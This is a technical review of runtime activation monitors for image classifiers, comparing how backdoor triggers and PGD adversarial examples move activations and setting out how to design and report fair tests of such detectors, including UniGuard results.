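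It isn't clear why the studies disagree. They differ in architecture, training and number of attack steps, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A weak backdoor alone doesn't explain the lack of drift in Abad and colleagues' ResNet-18, because PGD images did not drift with either the WaNet backdoor, which worked on only 60% of triggered images, or the BadNet backdoor, which worked on 97%. Drift to the target class requires a backdoor, so if a monitor detects PGD through this drift, its success on a backdoored model is little evidence that it would work on models without one.

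### Does PGD follow the backdoor direction?

An image can reach the target class without using the backdoor. To find out whether PGD images use it, Karayalçin and colleagues took the change v that PGD makes to the class token at each layer and computed its cosine similarity with the backdoor direction:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / ( |v| |r| )

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would rarely have a similarity outside ±0.1. The table gives average similarities for CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, split by whether PGD changed the model's prediction to the target class or to another class.

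| Layer | WaNet, target | WaNet, other | BPP, target | BPP, other | BadNet, target | BadNet, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.67 | −0.04 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 11 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

With WaNet and BPP, the images that reach the target class are already moving along the backdoor direction at layer 6, while with BadNet they do so only weakly and near the end of the network. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this late movement mostly to the images' new label, which fits the evidence that the direction includes ordinary features of the target class. They suggest that PGD can exploit stealthy triggers because these make small changes that fit within its perturbation budget. BadNet's white square would need far larger changes to individual pixels.

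I would not lean too hard on that rule, a cautious reader might say, and the other models give some reason for such caution.

SSBA is also stealthy, but in the CIFAR-100 model with 5% poisoning, only one of the 3,200 images reached its target class. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the SSBA images that reached the target had an average similarity of 0.81 at layer 6. With WaNet on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, 38% of images reached the target class, but their average similarity at layers 7 and 8 was only slightly above 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Many of these images must have reached the target class through a different mechanism.

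Abad and colleagues also used targeted PGD to push images toward the backdoor's target class on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. At 8/255, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four triggers and on 22% for InputAware. They note that success doesn't prove the perturbation used the backdoor, since it can make the model classify a cat as a dog through the features of real dogs. They built a feature-guided attack that adds a reward for moving along the backdoor direction to the usual PGD objective. This attack aligned with the direction more closely than targeted PGD did, though they describe the two attacks as similar. However, they measured alignment at the last feature layer, where the new label alone could account for some of it.

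### Starting from triggered images

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran PGD on images that already carried the trigger, with 15 steps instead of five. Here the attack pushes the image out of the target class, often back to its original class. They give the share that return as 20% to 50%, which describes CIFAR-100. The counts in their supplement support a narrower range of 18% to 33% for six of the seven triggers on that data set. For the seventh, TrojanNN, the main table gives 35% to 48%, but the counts give 5% to 11%. The counts also give 13% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and 4% to 17% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, even the low figures are well above what an even spread across classes would give, which is understandable, since the original object is still in the picture.

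The activations move against the backdoor direction. In the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, the average similarity between the movement and this direction at layer 11 was between −0.66 and −0.92 for six triggers, whether or not the image regained its original label. TrojanNN was again the exception, with an average of −0.68 for images that regained their original label and −0.18 for the rest.

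Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that PGD has to reverse the backdoor feature. A negative similarity in the late layers does not establish this, because leaving the target class would produce one anyway. The middle layers are more informative. For SSBA, the similarity was already −0.79 at layer 6, which looks like a reversal of the trigger's effect. For InputAware, it was −0.01 at layer 9 and became strongly negative only at layer 11, so PGD may have just overridden the backdoor in the late layers.

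### A shared shift, or a different one for each input

The first proposed difference between the attacks is that a trigger shifts every input's activations in roughly the same direction, while PGD shifts each input's activations in their own direction. There is good evidence for the claim about triggers, since adding one fixed vector to clean images gave nearly 94% of them the target label.

The evidence on PGD is more mixed. In the later layers, PGD perturbations that miss the target class mostly have little similarity to the backdoor direction. They could still share some other direction, but none of these studies compared the perturbations with each other.

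In the early layers, PGD perturbations tend to shift activations in similar directions. In the CIFAR-10 model with an SSBA backdoor and 1% poisoning, the shifts' similarity to the backdoor direction at layer 1 averaged −0.69 for images that missed the target class and −0.68 for those that reached it, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. A large set of shifts with an average similarity of −0.69 to one fixed direction must have an average pairwise similarity of at least 0.69², or about 0.48. The earlier arithmetic, in which PGD shifts largely cancelled over a batch, would therefore not apply at that layer.

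This could help an offline monitor that reads an early layer. But the shared part of the shift is the same whether or not the attack reaches the target class, so it probably reflects the fine-grained noise that PGD adds to any image. Random noise of the same size might produce a similar shift, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not test this. A monitor that relied on this signal might also flag harmless images from a noisy camera.

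Some triggers do not produce a shared shift either. InputAware, WaNet and BPP triggers vary with the image, and adding their average shift in the early layers did not reproduce their full success rate. The contrast with PGD is therefore clearest for fixed-patch triggers in the later layers.

### The layer at which an input leaves its class

If triggers and PGD moved an input away from its true class at different depths, a monitor that compares layers, such as NIC or TED, could detect one attack and miss the other.

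In the oldest direct comparison, Jin and colleagues (2020) found no such difference. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on each layer's activations and recorded how often the predicted label changed from one layer to the next. The label rarely changed for clean images. Both triggered images and adversarial examples stayed close to their original class in the first few layers and switched in deeper ones, and the patterns were so similar that the researchers thought it very hard to tell the attacks apart this way. Their networks were small by present standards, their triggers were fixed patterns, and their adversarial examples came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, not PGD.

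Karayalçin and colleagues found that the depth at which steering the class token starts to work depends on the trigger. Steering has almost no effect in early layers, then becomes effective quite suddenly, over two or three layers. For SSBA this happened around layers 5 and 6 on all three data sets. Fixed patches reached the class token in later layers, probably because the model has to detect parts of the pattern at different positions before it can combine them. Smaller tests on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, gave a similar ordering, with WaNet taking effect in the middle layers and BadNet only in the last few.

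The depth at which PGD perturbations aligned with the backdoor direction varied between models. In the WaNet model in the table above, the perturbations that reached the target class aligned with it between layers 5 and 6. In the BadNet model, they had barely done so by layer 10. Triggers differ from one another in depth about as much as any of them differs from PGD, so depth alone seems a poor way to tell the two attacks apart. The similarity helps a monitor that only has to separate both attacks from clean inputs.

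### Stability under further change

The third proposed difference has more direct support. Triggered inputs tend to keep their wrong label when something else changes, while adversarial examples tend to lose theirs.

Jin and colleagues made 100 copies of each model, adding random noise to the weights of the fully connected layers in each copy. They ran 500 clean images, 500 adversarial examples and 500 triggered images through the copies. With a little noise, most adversarial examples changed label in many of the copies, while the clean and triggered images rarely did. With more noise, most clean images changed label too, but triggered images mostly kept theirs.

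Adding random noise to an adversarial example often restores the correct label, and a detector called region-based classification relies on this. Feature squeezing, another detector, smooths the image or reduces its number of colours and checks whether the model's output changes. Jin and colleagues found that neither detector worked well on triggered images, because the trigger still worked after these changes.

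They attribute the difference to the attacker's aims. A single trigger has to move every image across the decision boundary, so it pushes most of them well past it. An adversarial perturbation only has to move one image across, and the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps that perturbation as small as it can.

This last point limits how far the experiment's results apply to PGD, which doesn't have to stop at the boundary. Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 1, and the attacker can reduce that lead by 2.5 within the budget. A minimal attack stops when the lead is just below zero, whereas PGD reaches −1.5 if it runs to the end. Noise that shifts the scores by 0.5 could undo the first attack but not the second. PGD images may therefore be considerably more stable than those Jin and colleagues tested, particularly with a large budget and many steps.

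A later experiment used PGD to measure how stable triggered images are. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, planted six different backdoors in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many PGD steps each training image needed before its predicted label changed. For all six, triggered images generally needed more steps than clean ones. The gap was larger for WaNet, TrojanNN and a dynamic trigger than for BadNet and a blended picture. For at least 40% of the triggered images, the prediction changed to the true label.

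Yin and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the strong link between trigger and target label, and note that triggered images usually have smaller gradients. The size of the gradient can't be the direct cause, because PGD uses only its sign. More likely, the target class leads by a wide margin, which takes more steps to remove.

Triggered inputs are not always this stable. Yin and colleagues found that some triggered images changed label after only a few steps, and that the typical number of steps varied between backdoors, so no single cut-off would suit them all. When Jin and colleagues switched off random neurons instead of adding noise to the weights, triggered digits in their small MNIST model were about as fragile as clean ones. Tang and colleagues tested STRIP on triggers that work on only one source class and found that these are also less stable.

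For a monitor, the direction of the difference matters as much as its size. STRIP looks for unusual stability, so it is badly suited to fragile adversarial examples, while a monitor that flags unusual fragility would be badly suited to stable triggered images. Jin and colleagues dealt with this by running two tests, first with a little noise to find adversarial examples and then with more noise to find triggered images.

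They also measured how far attacked inputs lie from clean images with the same predicted label. One measure, kernel density, averages a quantity over those clean images:

K(x) = average of exp( −d² / σ² )

Here d is the distance between the activations of x and those of a clean image in the last hidden layer, and σ is a width that the tester chooses. A clean image at distance σ contributes 0.37, and one at twice that distance only 0.02, so an isolated input gets a low score. Triggered images were much more isolated than adversarial examples on digits, on traffic signs and on faces with a small square as the trigger. On faces with a watermark spread over the whole picture, clean, triggered and adversarial images all had similar scores. A second measure, which compares the distances to an input's nearest clean neighbours, scored the two attacks similarly on digits and traffic signs. Whether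 triggered inputs look more abnormal than adversarial ones can therefore depend on the trigger and the measure.

### Reading clusters in a plot

Papers on these attacks often include a two-dimensional plot of activations in which attacked inputs form their own cluster. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the plot was made.

Karayalçin and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the activations onto the two directions in which they vary most. This projection never increases the distance between points, so groups that are clearly apart in the plot are also apart in the full layer. But groups that overlap in the plot may still be well separated in one of the hundreds of directions that PCA left out.

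Plots made with t-SNE or UMAP are harder to interpret. These methods try to keep neighbouring points together but do not preserve larger distances, so the gap between two clusters in the plot is a poor measure of how far apart they are in the network.

A genuine cluster may also form because the images share a predicted label. In its last layers, a classifier groups images by the label it is about to give them, and all images with a working trigger get the same label. The useful comparison is therefore with clean images of the target class. If triggered images form a separate group from those, the network is processing them differently. If they are compared only with clean images of other classes, the cluster may show only that the attack worked.

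A visible gap between clean and attacked inputs in a plot doesn't guarantee a good detection rate. Researchers usually use the attacked inputs when choosing the plot's two directions, but a monitor's threshold has to be set from clean inputs alone. A plot of a few hundred points also contains few of the rare clean inputs that determine the false-positive rate. Attacks not included in the plot, such as PGD with a different budget or with an extra loss term that keeps activations close to normal, could produce activations that fall elsewhere.

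## Designing the test

Triggers and PGD perturbations are alike in some ways and different in others, so the only reliable way to find out how a backdoor monitor handles PGD is to test it. Published tests of backdoor defences are often poor models to copy. In the systematic review *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, most of the attacks were old ones with visible triggers, and only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. The review covers many kinds of defence besides runtime monitors, but the same faults can spoil a test on PGD. The steps below are in the order a tester would carry them out, because mistakes in the early ones are hard to fix later.

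### Fix the monitor on clean data

The tester should choose the layer, the scoring rule and the threshold using only clean inputs, before generating any attacks. Anyone who looks at the attack images first will tend to pick whatever works on them. If twelve layers carry no signal and their scores are independent, the best of the twelve will still have an AUROC of about 0.57 on average when each is tested on 100 attack images and 100 clean ones. The tester should also fix the direction of the score in advance, because an AUROC of 0.2 becomes 0.8 if the tester decides afterwards that low scores are the abnormal ones. A tester who has to tune on attacks should use one attack and one set of images, then report results on different attacks and images.

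The clean data should be in three separate parts, for fitting the monitor, setting the threshold and measuring the false-positive rate. Images that the monitor has already seen tend to look too normal to it, so a threshold based on them will be too low and will cause extra false alarms. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, and set its threshold with a simple rule. They sort the scores of n fresh clean images from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where

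k = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉

α is the intended false-positive rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and a target of 1%, k is 991, so the monitor flags any input that scores above the 991st-lowest score. A target of 1% needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score. If future clean inputs come from the same source as these images, the rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below α on average.

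A threshold set from a single calibration set can still give a false-positive rate far from the target. If the threshold is the highest of 100 clean scores, there is a 13% chance that the actual rate is above 2%, and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. At a target of 5%, Yun and colleagues found that the actual rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points over repeated draws of 100 images, compared with 0.6 for draws of 1,000. Fu and colleagues recommend 100 clean images as enough for their monitor, but found that a target of 1% gave an actual rate of 4% at this size. A paper that reports only the target rate may therefore be comparing monitors whose actual rates are quite different.

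Harmless changes to the inputs can greatly increase a monitor's false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but it flagged 79% of clean images after pixelation and 35% after added Gaussian noise. Resetting the threshold on images with the same change brought both rates back to about 5%. The clean images in a test should therefore come from the same camera, and go through the same compression and resizing, as the inputs the deployed system will receive.

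### Test a clean model and a backdoored one

The tester needs at least two copies of the model, with the same architecture, data and training settings except that one training set contains poison. Each copy needs its own fitted monitor and threshold, and PGD images computed from its own gradients.

The backdoored copy tests whether the monitor works. The monitor should catch triggered inputs in this copy about as well as its designers report. If it doesn't, a poor result on PGD may only mean that the tester made a coding mistake or read the wrong layer. The clean copy represents what most users have. It has no backdoor, so drift towards a backdoor's target class can't help the monitor detect attacks. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of model and found that detection rates for PGD differed by only about one point.

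The researchers did not run triggered images through the clean model, calling this irrelevant because a trigger has no effect there. That lack of effect makes the clean model a useful control. If the monitor flags a white square on a model that never learned to respond to it, the monitor is reacting to how the image looks, and some of its success on the backdoored copy has the same cause.

Abad, Krček and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how a defence affects a model without a backdoor. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 models that had no backdoor, average accuracy after the defence ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. Many of those defences modify the model. A monitor does not, but it can make a clean model just as useless by rejecting good inputs.

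The test needs at least one copy of each kind. When the reviewers repeated a single experiment ten times, accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Where possible, testers should train several copies from different random starting points and report the spread of results.

### Run PGD and record its settings

"We used PGD" describes a family of attacks, some much weaker than others. A reader needs the following settings to repeat the test or to judge how hard it was:

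| Setting | Example of a full record | A common error |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | L∞, 8/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1 | The code applies the budget after dividing pixels by a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the real budget is only about 2/255 |
| Steps and step size | 50 steps of 0.002 | Ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel by at most 5/255, so much of the budget goes unused |
| Start and restarts | Random start, five restarts, keeping the image with the highest loss | One unlucky start makes the model look more robust than it is |
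| Loss | Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | Another loss may leave the model more or less confident in the wrong label, which changes what the monitor sees |
| Target class | None, or the same named class for every image | A shared target pushes all images towards one class and can make a batch easier to detect |
| Saved values | Rounded to 256 brightness levels | Attack images keep values between levels, which clean images never have, and the monitor picks this up |

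Yun and colleagues provide a good model in a table that lists the loss, budget, steps, step size and starting point for every attack they ran. But they give the number of PGD restarts only as "conventional or default", so readers have to guess the number.

The next check is whether the attack works without the monitor. On a model with no special training, accuracy should fall steadily to near zero as the budget grows. Yun and colleagues used a version of PGD that limits Euclidean distance and saw accuracy fall from 40% at a budget of 0.1 to zero at 0.6. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack probably has a bug, and the monitor's detection rate would be measured on images that no competent attacker would send.

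### Count successes and attempts separately

The attack should start from images that the model classifies correctly, because otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes may count as successes. The choice of starting images can change the success rate a lot. When Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon, PGD fooled the model on 3,339 of 4,000 images, or 83%. But the model's accuracy was 84%, so it would have classified only about 3,360 of those images correctly without the attack. If the 3,339 exclude images that the model already misclassified, PGD's success rate on correctly classified images was about 99%.

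A test should report the detection rate for all attempted attacks and the rate for successful ones, because either can be higher. Yun and colleagues ran an attack designed to evade their detector on a model trained to resist perturbations, which still classified 55.9% of the attacked images correctly. The detector flagged 73% of all attacked images but only 62% of those that fooled the model, a rate calculated from their other figures. On a less resistant model, it flagged 64% of all attacked images and 71% of the successful ones.

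The joint success rate combines the model's errors with the monitor's:

joint success rate = success rate against the model × (1 − detection rate on successful attacks)

If an attack fools the model 85% of the time and the monitor catches 97% of those successes, the joint success rate is 0.85 × 0.03, or 2.6%. The monitor's miss rate must be measured only on attacks that fool the model. For the resistant model above, using the miss rate on all attempts would give 0.441 × 0.27, or 11.9%, but the measured joint success rate was 16.9%.

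A low joint success rate doesn't prove that the monitor is good, since a very robust model would produce one without a monitor. The paper should therefore give the attack's success rate without the monitor alongside the joint rate. An attacker may also try more than once. At a 2.6% success rate per attempt, someone who sends 100 different attack images has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent and nobody acts on the alarms.

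### Rule out easier explanations

A high detection rate shows that attack images differ from clean ones in some way the monitor can measure. That difference may have little to do with how the model reached its wrong answer. Image noise, unusual confidence and an unusual mix of predicted labels can all produce a high detection rate, so each needs its own control.

The tester adds random noise of the same size as the attack perturbation to clean images, keeps those whose predicted label does not change, and runs them through the monitor at the same threshold. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 is usually too small to match a PGD perturbation with the same limit, because its root-mean-square size is only 4.6/255, while PGD tends to push many pixels to the limit. Randomly flipping the sign of each pixel's change in the PGD perturbation gives a closer match. Another good control is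 a perturbation that PGD computed for a different image, which keeps the fine texture but usually doesn't fool the model.

*When Not to Classify* (2017) used an early version of this control, with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and variance of the FGSM perturbation. It left out CIFAR-10 because colour photographs are already noisy, which is a weak reason, since a monitor may still respond to the extra noise. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats how often a detector flags randomly noisy images as a result in its own right, which seems appropriate for any system with a real camera. In a noise control by Yun and colleagues, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, their detector flagged 4.5% of images with noise of 8/255 and 17.5% with noise of 32/255. Noise alone therefore can't explain the detector's results at the usual perturbation budget, but it could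 explain some of them at a much larger one.

Confidence is a harder confound to rule out. Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes leave the model with low confidence, while PGD that runs for all its steps can leave it with higher confidence than it has on most clean images. A monitor could detect either extreme rather than the attack itself. *DNNShield* (2022) reports that clean images with low confidence are sensitive to added noise, much as adversarial examples are, so a detector based on noise can confuse the two. One of the two scores that Yun and colleagues combine includes the entropy of the model's output. When they removed that term, the score's AUROC on PGD fell from 0.99 to 0.59. Removing the term for changes in the inner layers lowered the AUROC almost as much, so the score clearly depends on confidence, but not on confidence alone.

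As a control, a tester should pair each attack image with a clean image that has the same predicted label and nearly the same top probability, then compute the AUROC on these pairs. The tester should also try the top probability alone as a monitor, along with one or two simple measures of the input image. If any of these does as well as the full monitor, the inner layers have added nothing. Sateesan and Dushku made this kind of comparison on images with severely altered contrast. At a 1% false-positive rate, the standard deviation of the pixels alone caught 82% of these images, compared with 76% for all eight of TERMon's features together.

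Predicted labels can also make a monitor seem better at detecting attacks than it is. Suppose that 1% of clean inputs receive some rare label, and that the monitor flags half of these because its trusted set contained too few examples of that label. Its overall false-positive rate could still be only about 1%. If PGD then targets the rare label, the monitor will flag about half of the attack images even if it can't distinguish them from clean inputs with the same label. The fix is to compare attack images with clean inputs of the same predicted class, and to report the false-positive rate for each class.

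The test also needs ordinary misclassified images as a control, because a monitor that compares layers may react to any wrong label. If it flags these images about as often as successful PGD images, it is detecting errors in general, which may be useful but is a different finding. A reader can sometimes rule this out from the reported rates alone. For example, if a model misclassifies 5% of clean images and the monitor flags 1% of clean images, the monitor flags at most a fifth of the errors. If it detects 97% of PGD images at the same threshold, it must be responding to more than the wrong label.

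### Use several attacks

Weaker attacks can be harder to detect than PGD, so a good result on PGD may not apply to them. Fu and colleagues tested ContraNet, a detector that compares an image with a reconstruction based on the predicted label. At a preset false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 94% of successful PGD images but only 48% of FGSM images and 18% of JSMA images. TERMon also detected PGD more often than FGSM, though it did badly on both.

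*SafetyNet* (2017) offers a likely reason for part of this pattern. In its experiments, adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence tended to have more abnormal activations and were easier to catch. DeepFool images were sometimes hard to detect, but running the attack for more iterations made them easier to detect. A test that uses only full-length PGD may therefore test the monitor on some of its easiest cases.

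A reasonable set of attacks would include PGD at two or three budgets, PGD that stops when the label changes, targeted PGD, FGSM, a minimal attack such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, and one attack that uses only the model's outputs. The main result should be the worst detection rate, not the average, because the attacker chooses the attack. A monitor that catches three attacks 97% of the time and a fourth 30% of the time averages about 80%, but an attacker who has tried all four will use the fourth and be caught only 30% of the time.

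Variety matters more than number for both these attacks and the triggers used on the backdoored copy. Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend the same for triggers, data sets and model families, and warn against testing only difficult attacks because some defences failed on simple ones. Against one clustering defence, the plain BadNets trigger still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. All the attacks in this step are static. Adaptive attacks, which take the monitor into account, need a separate test.

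### Report a low false-positive rate and its margins

AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but whether a monitor is usable depends on its detection rate at a low false-positive rate. A monitor with a fairly high AUROC can still have a very low detection rate on real data. Sateesan and Dushku found that output entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836, but caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false-positive rate.

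Reporting both the AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate also lets a reader check one against the other. Yun and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.999 for their detector on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In another table, the detector catches only 93.9% of AutoAttack images at a false-positive rate of 50%. A detector with that result can't have an AUROC above 0.97, so the two figures must come from different images or different versions of the detector.

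Each rate needs a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n inputs, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A detection rate of 97% on 1,000 attack images has a margin of 1.1 percentage points, so a rival at 96% is not clearly worse. On 100 images, the margin is 3.3 points. The formula for these margins doesn't work when the monitor misses nothing, but dividing 3 by the number of images gives a rough upper limit on the miss rate. Fu and colleagues had only 144 successful images from their slowest attack, and a perfect score on those is still compatible with a miss rate of 2%. The margins account only for the choice of test images, not for the additional variation between separately trained models.

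Estimating false-positive rates requires larger samples than estimating detection rates because false positives are rare. With 1,000 clean images and a true rate of 1%, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, more than half the rate itself. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points takes about 9,500 clean images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Even an accurately measured 1% may be far too high in use. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks that would fool the model. A monitor with a 97% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 97 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows what a stricter threshold would achieve if the detection rate stayed at 97%, which is optimistic:

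| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Clean test images needed to confirm the rate, if the monitor flags none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

The last row is the only one in which half the alarms would be real, and CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to confirm the rate in that row. Requiring several flags before raising an alarm helps with some threats. TERMon raises an alarm when it flags two of the last three inputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, this happens by chance in about 3 of every 10,000 windows if flags are independent. The rule suits a lasting fault such as corrupted weights, but a single PGD image could never set off the alarm by itself.

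The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues calculated overall accuracy under FGSM, counting every rejected clean image as an error. When 1% of inputs were attacks, accuracy was 91.6% at a 1% false-positive rate and 84.7% at a 10% false-positive rate. When half were attacks, accuracy was 81.6% at the 1% false-positive rate and 90.9% at the 10% rate. A test should therefore report results at several thresholds, so that users can apply their own estimate of the attack rate. It should also report how much time the monitor adds to each request. Only about 5% of the papers reviewed by Abad, Krček and colleagues gave running times.

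### A checklist for published tests

1. Did the researchers choose the layer, score and threshold before they saw the attack images? If they tuned on the same attack, treat the result as an upper limit.
2. Is the false-positive rate a measurement on fresh clean images, or only the preset value?
3. Is there a result for PGD on a model without a backdoor? If not, the monitor may depend on the backdoor.
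4. On the backdoored model, does the monitor catch triggers as well as its designers reported?
5. Could you rerun PGD from the description, and does it bring an ordinary model's accuracy close to zero?
6. Does the detection rate cover successful attacks, all attempts or both, and can you work out the joint success rate?
7. How often does the monitor flag random noise of equal size, ordinary misclassified images, and clean images with the same predicted label and similar confidence?
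8. Which attack had the lowest detection rate, and did the test include one that stops as soon as the label changes?
9. What is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, and how many clean and attack images does it rest on?
10. How many separately trained models did the researchers test, and do the results cover anything harder than MNIST and CIFAR-10?
11. Did anyone attack the model and the monitor together? If not, the result applies only to attackers who don't know that the monitor exists or who ignore it.

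## Results for monitors that follow an input through the layers

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether one activation monitor can catch both kinds of attack. They ran their monitor, UniGuard, on triggered images and on PGD images with the same scoring rule and the same preset false-positive rates. Using the same rates matters because a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose a separate threshold for each. They also ran three other detectors, two of them on attacks those detectors were not built for.

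### How UniGuard scores an input

Like TED, UniGuard looks for inputs that change class on their way through the network, but instead of ranking stored images it learns what a normal path through the layers looks like. It does so in four steps:

1. Record the output of every convolutional layer and reduce each one to 400 numbers with UMAP, the method behind many two-dimensional plots of activations. In the ResNet-18 that Fu and colleagues used, the first convolutional layer outputs 65,536 numbers and the last 8,192, so this step also gives every layer the same length.
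2. Treat the resulting 18 vectors as a sequence, as if the layers were moments in time, and pass them to an LSTM autoencoder. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. The encoder compresses the whole sequence into 60 numbers, and during training a decoder tries to rebuild the sequence from them. After training, UniGuard keeps only the encoder.
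3. Apply a Fourier transform to the 60 numbers, which re-expresses them as the strengths of different frequencies.
4. Pass the result to Deep SVDD, a one-class detector. This is a small neural network trained to map clean inputs close to a central point. UniGuard flags an input that lands too far from that point.

The detector in the last step is trained only on clean inputs, and the defender sets in advance the share of clean inputs that the detector may reject. Because none of the steps uses the predicted label, UniGuard can start processing the early layers while the model is still running, and it can also monitor models that predict a quantity instead of a class.

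The finding that 100 clean images are enough applies only to the fourth step. UMAP needs a few hundred images to give stable results, so for smaller trusted sets Fu and colleagues recommend using principal component analysis instead, or fitting UMAP on a similar data set such as CIFAR-100.

### Results on triggers and on PGD

Fu and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with five backdoored ResNet-18 models. Four of the models had as their triggers a white square (BadNet), warping (WaNet), a faint "Hello Kitty" picture blended over the image (Blend), and a faint pattern that differs from image to image (ISSBA). The fifth used SSDT, an attack from Mo and colleagues, who built TED. SSDT combines a trigger that varies between images with a backdoor that works on only one source class, and it had evaded earlier monitors of this kind.

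They then attacked each model with seven evasion methods: PGD, FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA and the Boundary attack. BIM, the basic iterative method, is close to PGD without the random start, and the Boundary attack needs only the model's outputs. PGD, FGSM and BIM had a budget of 8/255. For each white-box attack, they started from 3,000 clean images and kept only the adversarial examples that fooled the model.

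The table gives detection rates at a preset false-positive rate of 1%, with the measured false-positive rate in the last column.

| Backdoor in the model | Triggered images | PGD images | Lowest rate among the seven evasion attacks | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.2% | 96.6% | 96.4% (BIM) | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 99.3% | 98.0% | 96.5% (Boundary) | 0.8% |
| ISSBA | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.2% (DeepFool) | 1.0% |
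| Blend | 99.4% | 96.3% | 96.0% (Carlini-Wagner) | 0.6% |
| SSDT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 96.3% (PGD) | 1.0% |
| None | – | 97.3% | 96.4% (Boundary) | 0.9% |

UniGuard did slightly worse on PGD than on triggers, but its detection rates were high for both. The last row is the most important for most users. It also rules out drift towards a backdoor's target class as the explanation for the PGD results. Differences between rows mean little, because each row describes a single trained model.

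Raising the preset rate to 5% increased PGD detection on the clean model to 99.7%. The joint success rate is harder to work out because Fu and colleagues give success rates for the white-box attacks only as a range. If we use the top of that range, 96%, and the worst PGD result in the table, at most about 3.6% of PGD attempts would both fool the model and pass the monitor.

Fu and colleagues do not give PGD's step count or step size, so nobody can repeat the attack exactly. They tried only one budget and no version of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes. All of these attacks were static, and detection rates were lower in a separate test with an attacker who knew about the monitor.

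UniGuard also did well on harder problems, though these tests did not include PGD. Fu and colleagues chose the JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary attacks because they had been difficult for another detector to catch. At the same 1% setting, UniGuard caught 97.5% to 98.4% of the evasion images on ResNet-152, a much deeper network, and 97.4% to 98.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Results were similar for recordings of spoken digits, short film reviews, and a model that estimates age from face photographs.

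### What UniGuard may be detecting

On the clean model, UniGuard caught 97.5% of DeepFool images and 97.3% of PGD images. The similarity is surprising because most detectors are much better at catching either DeepFool's minimal changes or PGD's larger ones. It also makes it less likely that UniGuard responds mainly to added noise or to unusually high confidence, since in either case it should have missed many DeepFool images.

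Fu and colleagues prefer the explanation that an attacked input follows a path that starts in one class and ends in another, but many ordinary mistakes should follow such a path too. Their backdoored Tiny-ImageNet model classified only 61% of clean images correctly. If UniGuard's actual false-positive rate there was close to the preset 1%, and the clean test images included the model's mistakes, it flagged at most one in 39 of those mistakes. UniGuard therefore seems to be responding to something that deliberate attacks share and ordinary mistakes mostly lack.

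The similar detection rates across attacks could reflect a real and useful property of attacks, or they could be an accident of the test. For instance, if the attack software saved or scaled its images slightly differently from the clean ones, a sensitive monitor might flag every kind of evasion attack at about the same rate. An easy way to check would be to run clean images through the same software with a perturbation budget of zero. Fu and colleagues report no such control, and no test with random noise of the same size as the perturbations.

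### Removing parts of the monitor

Fu and colleagues removed the LSTM autoencoder and fed the reduced layer outputs straight into the one-class detector. At the 1% setting, detection of SSDT triggers fell from 99.0% to 1.8%, barely better than flagging inputs at random. They conclude that the order of the layers carries information that the LSTM captures and other monitors miss.

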